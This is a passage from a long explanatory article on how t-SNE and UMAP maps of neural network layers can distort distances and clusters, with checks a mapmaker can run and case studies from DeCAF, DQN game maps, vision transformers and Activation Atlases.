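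This can be useful if the extra coordinates are noise, because t-SNE then removes them and shows the groups underneath. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work saw the property this way. The map may help a mapmaker who wants to know which groups exist, but it doesn't show how separate those groups are in the layer.

### Impostor datasets

To measure separation, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other images in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the images in the nearest other group. The score is

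$$s(i)=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its images. A score near 1 means tight groups far apart, and 0 means no separation. If all distances within groups are 1 and all distances between groups are 4, the score is 0.75. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns them into 10.05 and 10.77, and the score drops to 0.07.

The paper's first theorem generalizes this. For any dataset divided into groups, there is another dataset with any chosen fraction of the original silhouette score and exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. The paper calls this second dataset an impostor. In the extreme case, a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score above 0.

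To make an impostor of a dataset, one scales all its squared distances down until the largest is some small number, adds 1 to each, and computes a set of points with the resulting squared distances. If the small number is 0.01, all the new distances lie between 1 and 1.005. Bergam and colleagues did this with measurements of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. The maps of the real cells and of the impostor were almost impossible to tell apart, though the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated.

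The impostor keeps all the distances in the same order, so each cell has the same nearest neighbour, the same second nearest and so on. The theorem is therefore no reason to distrust what a map shows about which cells are near each other. It also doesn't show that any real layer resembles an impostor. A mapmaker who has the activation vectors can check whether a layer does by computing the silhouette score from the layer distances, which can't be done from the picture alone.

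Conversely, a second theorem shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce with a given number of points can come from two datasets whose distances are as nearly identical as one likes. Bergam and colleagues illustrated this with 200 points, all at the same distance from one another. They changed the squared distances by about 1%, and different changes produced maps with strikingly different shapes. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, so the example is less artificial than it sounds.

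Reducing the data with PCA first, as van der Maaten did, breaks the exact cancellation but doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different silhouette scores but similar maps after PCA.

### One added point

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters as expected. They then added a single point at the average position of all 400, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA map of the same 401 points still showed both. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

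This happens because, in many dimensions, two random points from a round cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the centre. A point at the centre therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes a large share of their similarity, which leaves less for the members of their own cluster. Lower perplexities make this worse. At perplexity 1, all of a point's similarity is assigned to its nearest neighbour, and the paper proves that adding one point can make clustered data (silhouette 0.42) indistinguishable from data with no clusters.

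Photographs with a perfectly average activation vector are probably rare. But some maps plot averages of activation vectors, and mixing these averages with single images could produce this effect by accident. In an experiment with text, Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model, and added 220 points made by averaging. The silhouette score of the articles on the map fell by half.

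t-SNE hides how unusual outliers are. In the same experiment, 1,100 points far from all the articles did not weaken the topic clusters on the map. A further theorem shows that a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset cannot put a point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times their width, however extreme the point was in the data. In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw more than 0.2 times. t-SNE's averaging step gives an outlier a minimum share of similarity, and the outlier has to sit near something on the map to match it. When Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. A corrupted file or an unusual image in a photograph collection is therefore easier to find by sorting the images by distance to their nearest neighbour in the layer than by looking for isolated points on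 a t-SNE map.

### UMAP in the same tests

The proofs apply only to t-SNE, and the guarantee that separate clusters stay separate covers only round clusters with wide gaps between them. There are experiments on UMAP, but Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) wrote in *EmbedOR* that they knew of no significant theoretical guarantees about it.

UMAP's formula only approximately cancels a constant added to the squared distances. For the same four images, adding 100 to each squared distance changes the weights of A's links to B, C and D from 1, 0.54 and 0.05 to 1, 0.58 and 0.003. The links still go to the same images, because the order of the distances is the same. De Bodt and colleagues report that the choice of weights matters little.

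The experiments support this. When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP the single-cell data and the impostor, it drew much the same clusters from both, though in different positions. UMAP was also as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding one point did less damage than it did with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edges. Switching from t-SNE to UMAP therefore gives little protection from these faults.

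### Where the points start

Kobak and Linderman (2019), in *UMAP does not preserve global structure any better than t-SNE*, traced the evidence that UMAP keeps more of the large-scale arrangement to a difference in starting positions. In the earlier comparison, Becht and colleagues had started t-SNE from random positions, the default in its programs, but had started UMAP from a layout computed from the data by the older method of Laplacian eigenmaps. When Kobak and Linderman gave both methods the same kind of start, the two performed similarly, badly from random positions and better from informed ones.

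Both methods mostly move points relative to their neighbours, so any large-scale order present at the start tends to survive. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from a PCA map, which they found improves the final arrangement without making t-SNE's solution worse. They answer the objection that a PCA start imposes an arrangement by arguing that a random start does too, since the positions of the clusters then often depend on the random seed. They also recommend a perplexity of about 1% of the number of points. For 50,000 images that would be 500, far above the usual 5 to 50.

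Most t-SNE programs now start from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*. Older image maps may not have started that way. If Karpathy's run started from random positions, as van der Maaten's original program did, the placement of whole regions on Karpathy's map depended a good deal on chance.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

The longest argument about these maps comes from biology. Single-cell measurements record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, producing a long list of numbers like an image's activation vector. Biologists routinely turn these lists into t-SNE or UMAP maps to look for cell types.

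Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that this does more harm than good. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is the fraction of their combined members that appear in only one set, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by distance in the data and on the map, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or less. In the original data, some groups of cells were all equally close together and others were all equally far apart, but the map scattered both kinds in the same way.

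Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in any outline they chose while roughly preserving the distances between cells. Their best-known example, a map shaped like an elephant, preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes on the usual maps are arbitrary, and advised against using such maps even for exploration.

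Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reran the comparison and got the same numbers. They objected that both measures concern only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of its own type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for the elephant and for a PCA map. The share of true neighbours that were still neighbours on the map was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two.

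The cell-type labels were a weak point because the original studies had assigned them by clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types. PCA again scored best on preserving distances, but only t-SNE and UMAP separated the true types.

Lause and colleagues' reply is convincing about the elephant. A map on which nine in ten neighbours share a type is not arbitrary, even if its outline is. But Chari and Pachter's finding about distances still holds, and Lause and colleagues accept it. They agree that nobody should use the maps for further calculations, and that any idea taken from one needs to be tested in the original data. The two groups still disagree about whether a picture with these faults is a good source of ideas.

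Lause and colleagues found that the silhouette score was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. They take this as a sign that noise obscures the original distances, which are perhaps not worth preserving. Given the proofs above, Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Biologists can defend the sharper picture because they have some independent reasons to believe in cell types. But someone mapping a network's layer usually wants to know what the layer itself does, and if it barely separates wolves from huskies, a map that shows two distinct clusters is wrong.

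### What carries over to maps of images

The theorems hold for any list of vectors, so they apply to a layer of a vision network. The percentages measured on single-cell data don't carry over directly, because they depend on the data, the number of points and the settings. An image map may keep more or fewer of its true neighbours than the cell maps did, so the mapmaker has to measure how many it keeps.

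A picture's neighbours on an image map are usually somewhat reliable as a group. A photograph drawn among forty sailing boats is probably close to sailing boats in the layer, though the boat drawn beside it may not be its nearest neighbour there. The size of a region, the width of a gap and the position of one region relative to another are much less reliable. Karpathy's coloured borders avoid these distortions for adjacent pictures.

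However, a surprising pattern on a map can come from the layer itself rather than from the projection. In *InfoCIR*, Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for searching images with CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions in one shared space. On UMAP maps of CLIP's vectors, they saw images group by artistic style instead of by subject, and they adjusted the projection to counter this. UMAP draws its links between neighbours in the vectors it receives, so the images probably grouped by style because CLIP gives two watercolours similar vectors whatever they depict. In that case, the map would be faithful to the layer, even though it didn't group the images as the user wanted.

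### Checks a mapmaker can run

The most direct check is the share of true neighbours kept, which Lause and colleagues call kNN recall. For each image, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the layer and its $k$ nearest on the map, count how many appear in both, and average over the $n$ images:

$$R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|N_k^{\text{layer}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{map}}(i)|}{k}$$

With 50,000 images and $k=10$, chance alone would give a recall of 0.02%, so 20% is far better than random. However, it also means that eight of the ten images nearest to a given image on the map are not among its ten nearest in the layer.

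The large-scale arrangement needs a different measure, such as the rank correlation of distances. Take $m$ pairs of images, rank them by layer distance and again by map distance, and let $\delta$ be the difference between a pair's two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum\delta^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between the true distances and the distances on the map is 1 if the pairs of images have the same order in both, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A random sample of pairs is enough to estimate it. The same comparison can use distances between categories instead of single images, much as Chari and Pachter did with cell types.

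Neither check detects an impostor. Both use only the order of the layer distances, which is the same in the impostor as in the original, so a map would get the same scores whether it was compared with the impostor or the original. Detecting exaggerated clusters requires comparing the sizes of the distances, for example by computing the silhouette score in the layer and on the map. If it rises from 0.1 in the layer to 0.6 on the map, most of the visible separation comes from the projection.

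Repeating a run is easy and can show which features of a map arose by chance. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At perplexity 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five maps looked the same apart from rotation and reflection. But agreement between runs is weak evidence if they all start from the same PCA layout, and a method can produce the same error every time.

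van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, give an example of an accident that a second run exposed. They used UMAP to map 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, labelled with eight classes. In one run, another class cut one of the classes in two. In a second run with the same settings, it stayed whole.

They could tell which run was wrong because they had also checked the links that UMAP builds before it places any points. Their two measures need a label for every item. Precision is the share of an item's total link weight that goes to items with its own label:

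$$P(i)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,l(j)=l(i)}w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $l(i)$ is the label of item $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. Strict recall is the share of items with a direct link to $i$, out of those with the same label that $i$ ought to be connected to. Lenient recall also counts items connected to $i$ through a chain of items with the same label. The class that UMAP split had very high lenient recall, so its members were connected and the split must have happened when UMAP laid out the points.

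Van der Hoorn and colleagues also repeated Wattenberg's test with three clusters of 50 points. At perplexity 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and each cluster broke into fragments. At 68, both measures reached 1, even in the strict form. At 149, precision fell to 0.37, so most of the link weight joined points from different clusters. A mapmaker can use these measures to rule out bad perplexities before drawing a map. On the nerve fibres, the best overall perplexity was 606, but one class needed 1,331 to stay in one piece, and at that perplexity other classes began to merge.

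For photographs, the labels could be ImageNet's categories. Low precision would then show that the layer's neighbourhoods mix the categories, which is not an error in the map. High precision and recall still don't validate the map's gaps between categories, because the links contain no information about how far apart the categories are.

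## How the layer and the training task change which images are neighbours

How much a layer mixes the categories depends on its depth and on the network's training task. Several groups have studied this by keeping the projection method fixed and changing only the layer or the training task.

### The same photographs in an early and a late layer

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) made four t-SNE maps of the ImageNet validation photographs, the set that Karpathy used. They trained their own copy of AlexNet and mapped its first pooling layer and its sixth layer. The pooling layer follows the first convolution and keeps only the strongest output in each small neighbourhood of the grid. The sixth layer is the first of the two fully connected layers with 4,096 units. The other two maps used GIST and LLC, hand-designed methods for describing an image in numbers. GIST records the strength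 of edges at different orientations across the picture, and LLC describes small patches in terms of a dictionary of typical patches.

A thousand categories are too many to tell apart by colour, so Donahue and colleagues coloured the points by broader groups from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. These groups formed clear regions on the map of the sixth layer but not on the map of the first pooling layer. The GIST and LLC maps also had clusters, but ones that didn't match the groups.

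The training labels didn't include broader groups such as indoor and outdoor things. If the network had only formed a thousand tight groups in no particular order, the colours marking the broader groups would have been scattered over the map, since chance is unlikely to gather most of the related categories in one region. Scene layout doesn't explain the grouping either, because GIST describes layout and its map didn't separate the broader groups.

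The pattern also held for photographs of scenes, which the network had not been trained to classify. The SUN-397 dataset contains scenes from 397 categories, such as abbeys, diners and stadiums. On a map of the sixth layer, its indoor scenes again lay apart from its outdoor ones.

Donahue and colleagues also drew a map with the images themselves, which were photographs of office objects taken with either a webcam or a good digital camera. In the map of the sixth layer, photographs of scissors from both cameras overlapped in one cluster. In a map of the same photographs made with SURF, a hand-designed description built from distinctive points such as corners, only some of the scissors clustered, and the rest lay near chairs and mugs.

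A test on the full vectors supports what the map showed. A simple classifier trained on the camera photographs named 91.5% of the webcam objects correctly using the sixth layer's vectors, and 38.8% using SURF features, so changing the camera made little difference in that layer. Switching from Amazon product pictures to webcam photographs still mattered a lot. A classifier trained on the Amazon pictures got only 52.2% of the webcam objects right, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a few labelled webcam photographs. An object's background or lighting can therefore still affect its neighbours in the sixth layer.

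Donahue and colleagues also compared layers on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. With 30 training photographs per category, the same type of classifier reached 77.1% from the fifth layer, 84.8% from the sixth and 83.2% from the seventh. With a different classifier, the seventh layer did better than the sixth. When they replaced the learned weights with random ones, the features did about as well as traditional hand-designed ones, so the network's architecture alone doesn't explain the better grouping.

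### Lining up the maps of two layers

A viewer of the *DeCAF* maps can compare whole coloured regions, but can't follow a single photograph from one map to the next. *Parallel Embeddings* describes a tool that Yu and colleagues used to compare layers with pictures. It fills a t-SNE map of each layer with the nearest images and puts two of these collages side by side. A photograph's change of position between the two collages means little, because t-SNE can rotate or mirror the whole layout. The layers themselves also share no axes and usually differ in their number of units.

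In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021), Li and Scheidegger align the maps of different layers before showing them. Their program runs the same images through every layer and uses UMAP to reduce each layer's activation vectors to 15 dimensions. It then rotates one layer's points so that the images are as close as possible to their positions in the other layer being compared.

Let row $i$ of the table $X$ hold the 15 coordinates of image $i$ in one layer's map, and row $i$ of $Y$ its coordinates in the other, with both sets centred on zero. The program looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that solves

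$$\min_Q\|XQ-Y\|_F^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad Q^\top Q=I$$

The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared distances between each image's two positions. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the program chooses $Q$ to maximize that trace. It factors $X^\top Y$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ holds the non-negative singular values. The best choice is $Q=UV^\top$, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values.

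That sum also measures how well the two maps match. Li and Scheidegger divide it by the corresponding sums for each map alone:

$$s(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|X^\top X\|_*\,\|Y^\top Y\|_*}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The index is 1 if a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of size turns one map into the other.

A two-dimensional example shows what the index measures. Suppose images A, B, C and D lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on the first map. A second map is the same layout rotated by 90 degrees, so every image has moved but the distances between them haven't changed. The program rotates the layout back, and the index is 1. On a third map, A and C have swapped places. The squared coordinates on each map still sum to 10, but the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are now 5 and 0, so the index drops to 0.5. No rotation can undo the swap, because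 it changed which images are near A and C.

To check the index, Li and Scheidegger trained four small networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the index with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score computed directly from activation vectors. The two scores had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 over pairs of layers. So UMAP kept most of what CKA measures, at least when one number summarizes a whole layer, but it may still misplace single images. Two UMAP runs on the same layer can also differ by more than a rotation, so the index between two such runs would be a useful baseline for judging differences between layers.

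To show 15 dimensions on a screen, the tool slowly rotates the cloud of points and draws its changing two-dimensional projection. When the user switches layers, the points slide to their new, aligned positions. Li and Scheidegger's earlier article with Zhao, *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, used similar animation with a linear projection, which makes it easier to connect a movement on the screen with a change in the data. For large layers, they now prefer UMAP, because PCA would need too many dimensions to cover most of the variance. This brings back UMAP's distortions, though 15 dimensions leave more room to avoid them than two. On one late layer with 40,768 outputs, UMAP's mismatch fell sharply between two and four dimensions, fell a little more up to eight, and then levelled off. A flat UMAP map of that layer is therefore noticeably less accurate than one with a few more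 dimensions.

*NeuroMapper* follows a network during training using Aligned UMAP, a variant of UMAP that aligns a series of maps with one another as it projects the data.

### What moves from layer to layer

Li and Scheidegger used their tool on GoogLeNet with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls this network InceptionV1 and maps several of its layers with synthetic pictures. In Li and Scheidegger's maps of the first layers, photographs of similar overall colour were close together. A middle layer grouped dogs by the direction they faced, although the training labels contained only breeds. It also had a region of human faces, although few ImageNet categories refer to people.

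In the middle layer, photographs of dogs with their owners lay with other pictures of people. By the pooling layer near the end, a small group of them had moved towards the main cluster of dogs. Photographs of people holding fish stayed apart from the other fish until the fully connected layer just before the final probabilities. One possible explanation is that people often pose with a fish they have caught but rarely with one in the wild, so keeping information about the person helps the network recognise some kinds of fish. Li and Scheidegger didn't test this explanation, for example by painting out the people.

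Copies of GoogLeNet saved four times in each epoch, or pass through the training set, show how the map of a late layer changed during training. At first, all the photographs lay in a single blob. It gradually split into regions related to the categories, and the dogs gathered in one place before dividing into smaller clusters. The photographs and the network's design stayed the same throughout, so the change in neighbours came from training. The gaps between the clusters are less certain because UMAP tends to exaggerate them.

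Networks with different designs can learn similar neighbourhoods from the same task. A late layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50, another image classifier, had an index of 0.81. Dogs, vehicles and food formed matching regions in both. Electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet but were more spread out in ResNet-50. The result of such a comparison depends on the photographs used. Li and Scheidegger computed CKA between GoogLeNet's layers with photographs from one category at a time, and the scores differed between categories.

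### A network trained to play video games

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. For each action open to the player, it outputs a prediction of the total reward to come, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per move, a reward of 1 that arrives two moves later is worth 0.81. Training moves the prediction $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ on screen $s$ towards the target

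$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the move, $\gamma$ is the discount and $s'$ is the next screen. If the move ends the game, the target is just $r$.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a t-SNE map of DQN's last hidden layer for the game Space Invaders in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. In the game, the player shoots descending aliens and can shelter behind bunkers. The map coloured each point by the reward the network predicted and showed the game screen at selected points. Screens that looked alike usually lay close together. Some neighbouring screens looked fairly different, mainly in their bunkers, but had similar predicted rewards. Mnih and colleagues explained that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level.

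Two screens can have similar predicted values and still not be neighbours. DQN gave high values both to screens full of aliens and to nearly empty ones, since clearing the last aliens brings a new wave to shoot. These two kinds of screen lay in different parts of the map.

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used the same approach to study what DQN had learned in three games. For each game they recorded 120,000 screens and the 512 activations each screen produced in the last hidden layer. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then mapped them with Barnes-Hut t-SNE. They could colour the map by facts about the game, such as the ball's position, and click on a point to see its screen.

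In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks at the top of the screen. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around above the bricks. On the map, screens from before and after the tunnel was finished formed different clusters. Another cluster came from a fault in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console, which sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was finished. DQN predicted the same high reward for these screens as for those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the layer reflects how the game develops as well as the pixels.

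In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. Surfacing refills the oxygen if a diver is on board but loses the player a life if not, and only a few pixels show whether there is one. Screens with a diver on board formed their own clusters, although having a diver didn't raise the predicted reward. However, the network sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

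An expanded version of the paper by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) covers the first and last screens of games. DQN's training treats the value of every final screen as zero, and on the maps all final screens lay in a single zone. Appearance still made some difference in Seaquest, where final screens formed separate clusters depending on whether the submarine had turned black and white, dissolved into drops or disappeared. Opening screens also lay in small zones, though the network's predictions for them were wrong. The network takes in several successive frames, and at the start of a game the program fills the missing ones with zeros, which may explain why these inputs lay together.

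The training signal can differ from the goal of the game. In Pacman, a bonus box gives 100 points, but DQN's training caps every reward at 1. Zahavy and colleagues found that screens with the box formed their own cluster, with a fairly low predicted reward. A person who knew the rules but not the training procedure would expect a high predicted reward.

These interpretations rely heavily on the researchers' choice of colours and clusters. In the expanded paper, the researchers tried to reduce that dependence by using a program to find the clusters, and it recovered most of the stages they had identified in Breakout. But the program used the t-SNE coordinates together with the predicted reward, so it could reproduce false gaps in the map. Another problem is that successive screens look almost identical and usually require similar moves, so many neighbours on a game map may come from the same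 few seconds of play. A stricter test would find each screen's neighbours in the layer and leave out those from the same moments of the game.

### Why the task affects layer distance

The last hidden layer's link to the output explains part of this pattern. If $x$ and $y$ are the activation vectors of two inputs there, and $w_a$ holds the weights for output $a$, then the difference between their outputs is

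$$|w_a\cdot x-w_a\cdot y|=|w_a\cdot(x-y)|\le\|w_a\|\,\|x-y\|$$

The output can be a predicted reward in DQN or the score for a category in an image classifier. Inputs that need very different outputs can't have nearly identical vectors unless the weights are huge, so training has to separate Seaquest screens that look alike but call for different moves. For the same reason, neighbours in the layer have similar outputs even in an untrained network, so smooth colours on the map of Space Invaders are weak evidence of learning by themselves. Neighbours that look different are better evidence, because their pixels don't explain why they are close.

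Images with the same category scores aren't necessarily close together, however. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, each image has 4,096 activations but only 1,000 category scores, so there are at least 3,096 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting any score. Two photographs of lighthouses with the same scores may lie far apart along these directions. The training task doesn't require the network to remove such differences or to preserve them, which fits the loss of differences within a category that Hoyt and Owen found. The *DeCAF* map with scissors from two cameras is also consistent with this, as is the movement of dogs with owners towards other dogs.

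The distance between two images in a layer of a trained network therefore depends on both how the images look and what task the network learned. The relative influence of the two varies with depth, as in GoogLeNet. Images that are close together in a late layer may not look alike to a person, and the network might not treat them alike if it had learned another task.

### Features in a vision transformer

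The networks above are convolutional. Many newer ones are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and update one vector for each patch at every layer. They often have an extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied this vector in a small 12-layer transformer that they trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs.

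Järve and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few concept vectors from a learned dictionary. The CLS token's activation vector had 192 numbers, and the dictionary had 960 entries, about 32 of which were active for an image. They call each entry a feature and describe it by how strongly it responds to each of 50,000 photographs. To look for the same feature in another layer or at another stage of training, they ranked the photographs by its response in both places and correlated the rankings. The axes don't need to be aligned, because both rankings are of the same photographs.

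For each comparison, Järve and colleagues tried the original dictionary on the new vectors, looked for the best match in a dictionary trained on those vectors, and kept the higher of the two correlations. Picking the best of many candidates can make an accidental match look better than it is. They acknowledge that many zero responses, which are tied in rank, can also distort the scores.

Their results fit the idea that training makes neighbourhoods reflect the task. They called a feature class-specific if its response to one category was more than twice its response to any other. After the first epoch, 70 of the 825 active features they examined met this condition, or about 8%. By the end of training, 461 of 1,406 did, or about 33%, so most features were still not class-specific.

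Many features also became detectable in earlier layers as training continued, mostly during its first part. In the regions where this was strongest, the average shift was about two and a half layers. Shifts towards deeper layers were rare and never affected more than 4% of features. Deeper layers settled sooner than shallow ones, so maps of a shallow layer are likely to keep changing for longer.

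The evidence about depth is less clear. As expected, features in later layers were more specific to categories on a dataset with ten broad categories, but on ImageNet they responded to photographs from many categories. Järve and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of 960 features is too small to give each of the 1,000 categories its own feature, and a larger dictionary could test this. They also trained only with labels and looked only at the CLS token. A map of patches might show a different pattern, since patch vectors keep information about where things are in the image through most layers.

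## The Activation Atlas: synthetic pictures in place of dataset images

Maps of patches already existed for convolutional networks. In March 2019, Shan Carter of Google and colleagues published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas is a flat map like Karpathy's, but each point stands for one position in an image, and it shows synthetic pictures instead of photographs.

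Feature visualization had until then mostly shown what activates a single neuron, or what a layer computes for a single photograph. Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of a whole layer. They compared a chart of single neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, because neurons usually activate in combination and knowing the letters is little help in learning the words of English. In this comparison, the words are the activation vectors of real images. A million vectors are too many to look through, so they grouped similar ones and drew one picture for each group.

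### From a million patches to a grid

Carter and colleagues used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the same network that Li and Scheidegger mapped. They ran one million random images from the ImageNet training set through it and kept one activation vector per image, from a random position in the layer's grid. They avoided the edges of the grid, where the border of the image affects the outputs. Each vector describes one patch of one image and has one number for each of the layer's filters (512 in some layers).

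UMAP then placed the million vectors on a plane, and the program laid a regular grid over it. For each cell, it averaged the $m$ vectors $h_i$ that fell inside:

$$v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{cell}}h_i$$

The average uses the full vectors, not their map positions, so $v$ is also a vector in the layer's space. Finally, the program draws a feature visualization of $v$ in the cell. A cell with no vectors stays blank, so large gaps in the UMAP map remain visible, unlike in a nearest-image grid. The program can also scale each picture to show how many vectors its cell holds.

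### Drawing a picture of a vector

Feature visualization searches for an image that makes the layer produce a chosen vector. The program starts with random noise, runs it through the network and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the match with the target. It then adjusts all the pixels to improve the match, and repeats this many times. This alone tends to produce noisy images that mean nothing to a person, so the program also shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still match the target after such changes.

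Let $h_{x,y}$ be the vector that the synthetic image currently produces at position $(x,y)$, and $v$ the target. The usual objective is to make the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$ as large as possible. Carter and colleagues instead maximized

$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose a layer had two units and the target was (1, 0). An image that produces (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the target, and one that produces (2.5, 0) has only 2.5, so the usual objective prefers the first image, although most of its activation is in a unit that the target doesn't use. With $n=1$, the new objective gives them 1.8 and 2.5 and prefers the second. The pictures also improved when Carter and colleagues "whitened" the layer's space, which means rescaling it so that activations vary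 equally in all directions. They say they don't fully understand why.

### Which classes a cell supports

Each cell also has a label that names the class it supports most. The label comes from an attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector contributes to the network's score for a class. The score for class $c$ before the network turns it into a probability is called a logit, and the attribution is

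$$a_c=h_{x,y}\cdot\nabla_{h_{x,y}}\,\mathrm{logit}_c$$

The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's output rises. If one neuron outputs 3 and the score rises by 0.5 per unit of its output, the neuron contributes 1.5. If another outputs 2 and the score falls by 0.25 per unit, it contributes −0.5, and the total for the two is 1. The program averages these attributions over all the vectors in a cell.

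In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, each score depends linearly on the activations, so the calculation is straightforward. In earlier layers, the calculation is only an approximation. Carter and colleagues call the top classes in early layers fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings fits many classes.

### The atlas of mixed4c

The layer mixed4c is about halfway through the network. The top left of its atlas shows the eyes, fur and noses of mammal heads, with little distinction between species. Further down, the atlas shows fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground with no animal. Sandy and rocky ground blends into beaches, and beaches into lakes and oceans.

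In these regions, cells that show bare ground support the label "sandbar", but also "doormat" and "ant". Cells that show water support "starfish", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus", although no animal appears in them. The layer apparently represents water in much the same way whether the class is a shore or an animal that lives near one. This would be hard to see in a map of whole photographs, because viewers would notice the animals and overlook the water.

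The other side of the atlas shows text, with people above it. ImageNet has few classes for people, and the cells showing them support classes for things people use or wear, such as "flute" and "bow tie". The people in these synthetic pictures all have a similar skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Round fruit appears nearby, sorted mostly by colour.

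Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the map along which the pictures change gradually. Along one path through the fruit region, the number and size of the fruits change, and a path through the people region runs from a single person to a crowd. Another goes from water to a beach and then to rocky cliffs. In the plant region, the pictures along one path become more blurred. The blur might help the network estimate size, because a close-up of an insect has a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey.

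Carter and colleagues warn, however, that they drew these paths on the finished map and don't know how the paths run in the layer. UMAP may have put one fruit beside many fruits only because it had to put them somewhere. The average vectors along a path could test this. If the layer represents the number of fruits as a gradual change, the distance between each cell's average vector and the first cell's should grow steadily along the path. They don't report these distances, so the sequences only suggest how the layer is organized.

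### From mixed4a to mixed4e

Atlases of five successive layers show regions becoming more distinct from one layer to the next. Mixed4a has a vague area of mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and food between them. By mixed4c, the map has small peninsulas for different subjects, and the regions continue to specialize through mixed4d and mixed4e.

The pictures become more specific in later layers. Among the cells that support "cabbage", those in the early layer mixed3b show nothing recognisable as a vegetable, those in mixed4c show leaves that could belong to any plant, and those in mixed5b show leaves curled into a ball. Concepts can also merge. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but mixed5b has cells that combine them.

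Carter and colleagues examined the class "fireboat" in the same way. In mixed5b, a few regions contribute strongly to it. In mixed4d, the contributions come from separate groups of cells that show windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows support "streetcar" even more than "fireboat", and the surrounding buildings or water help distinguish the two classes. The researchers chose these examples by hand.

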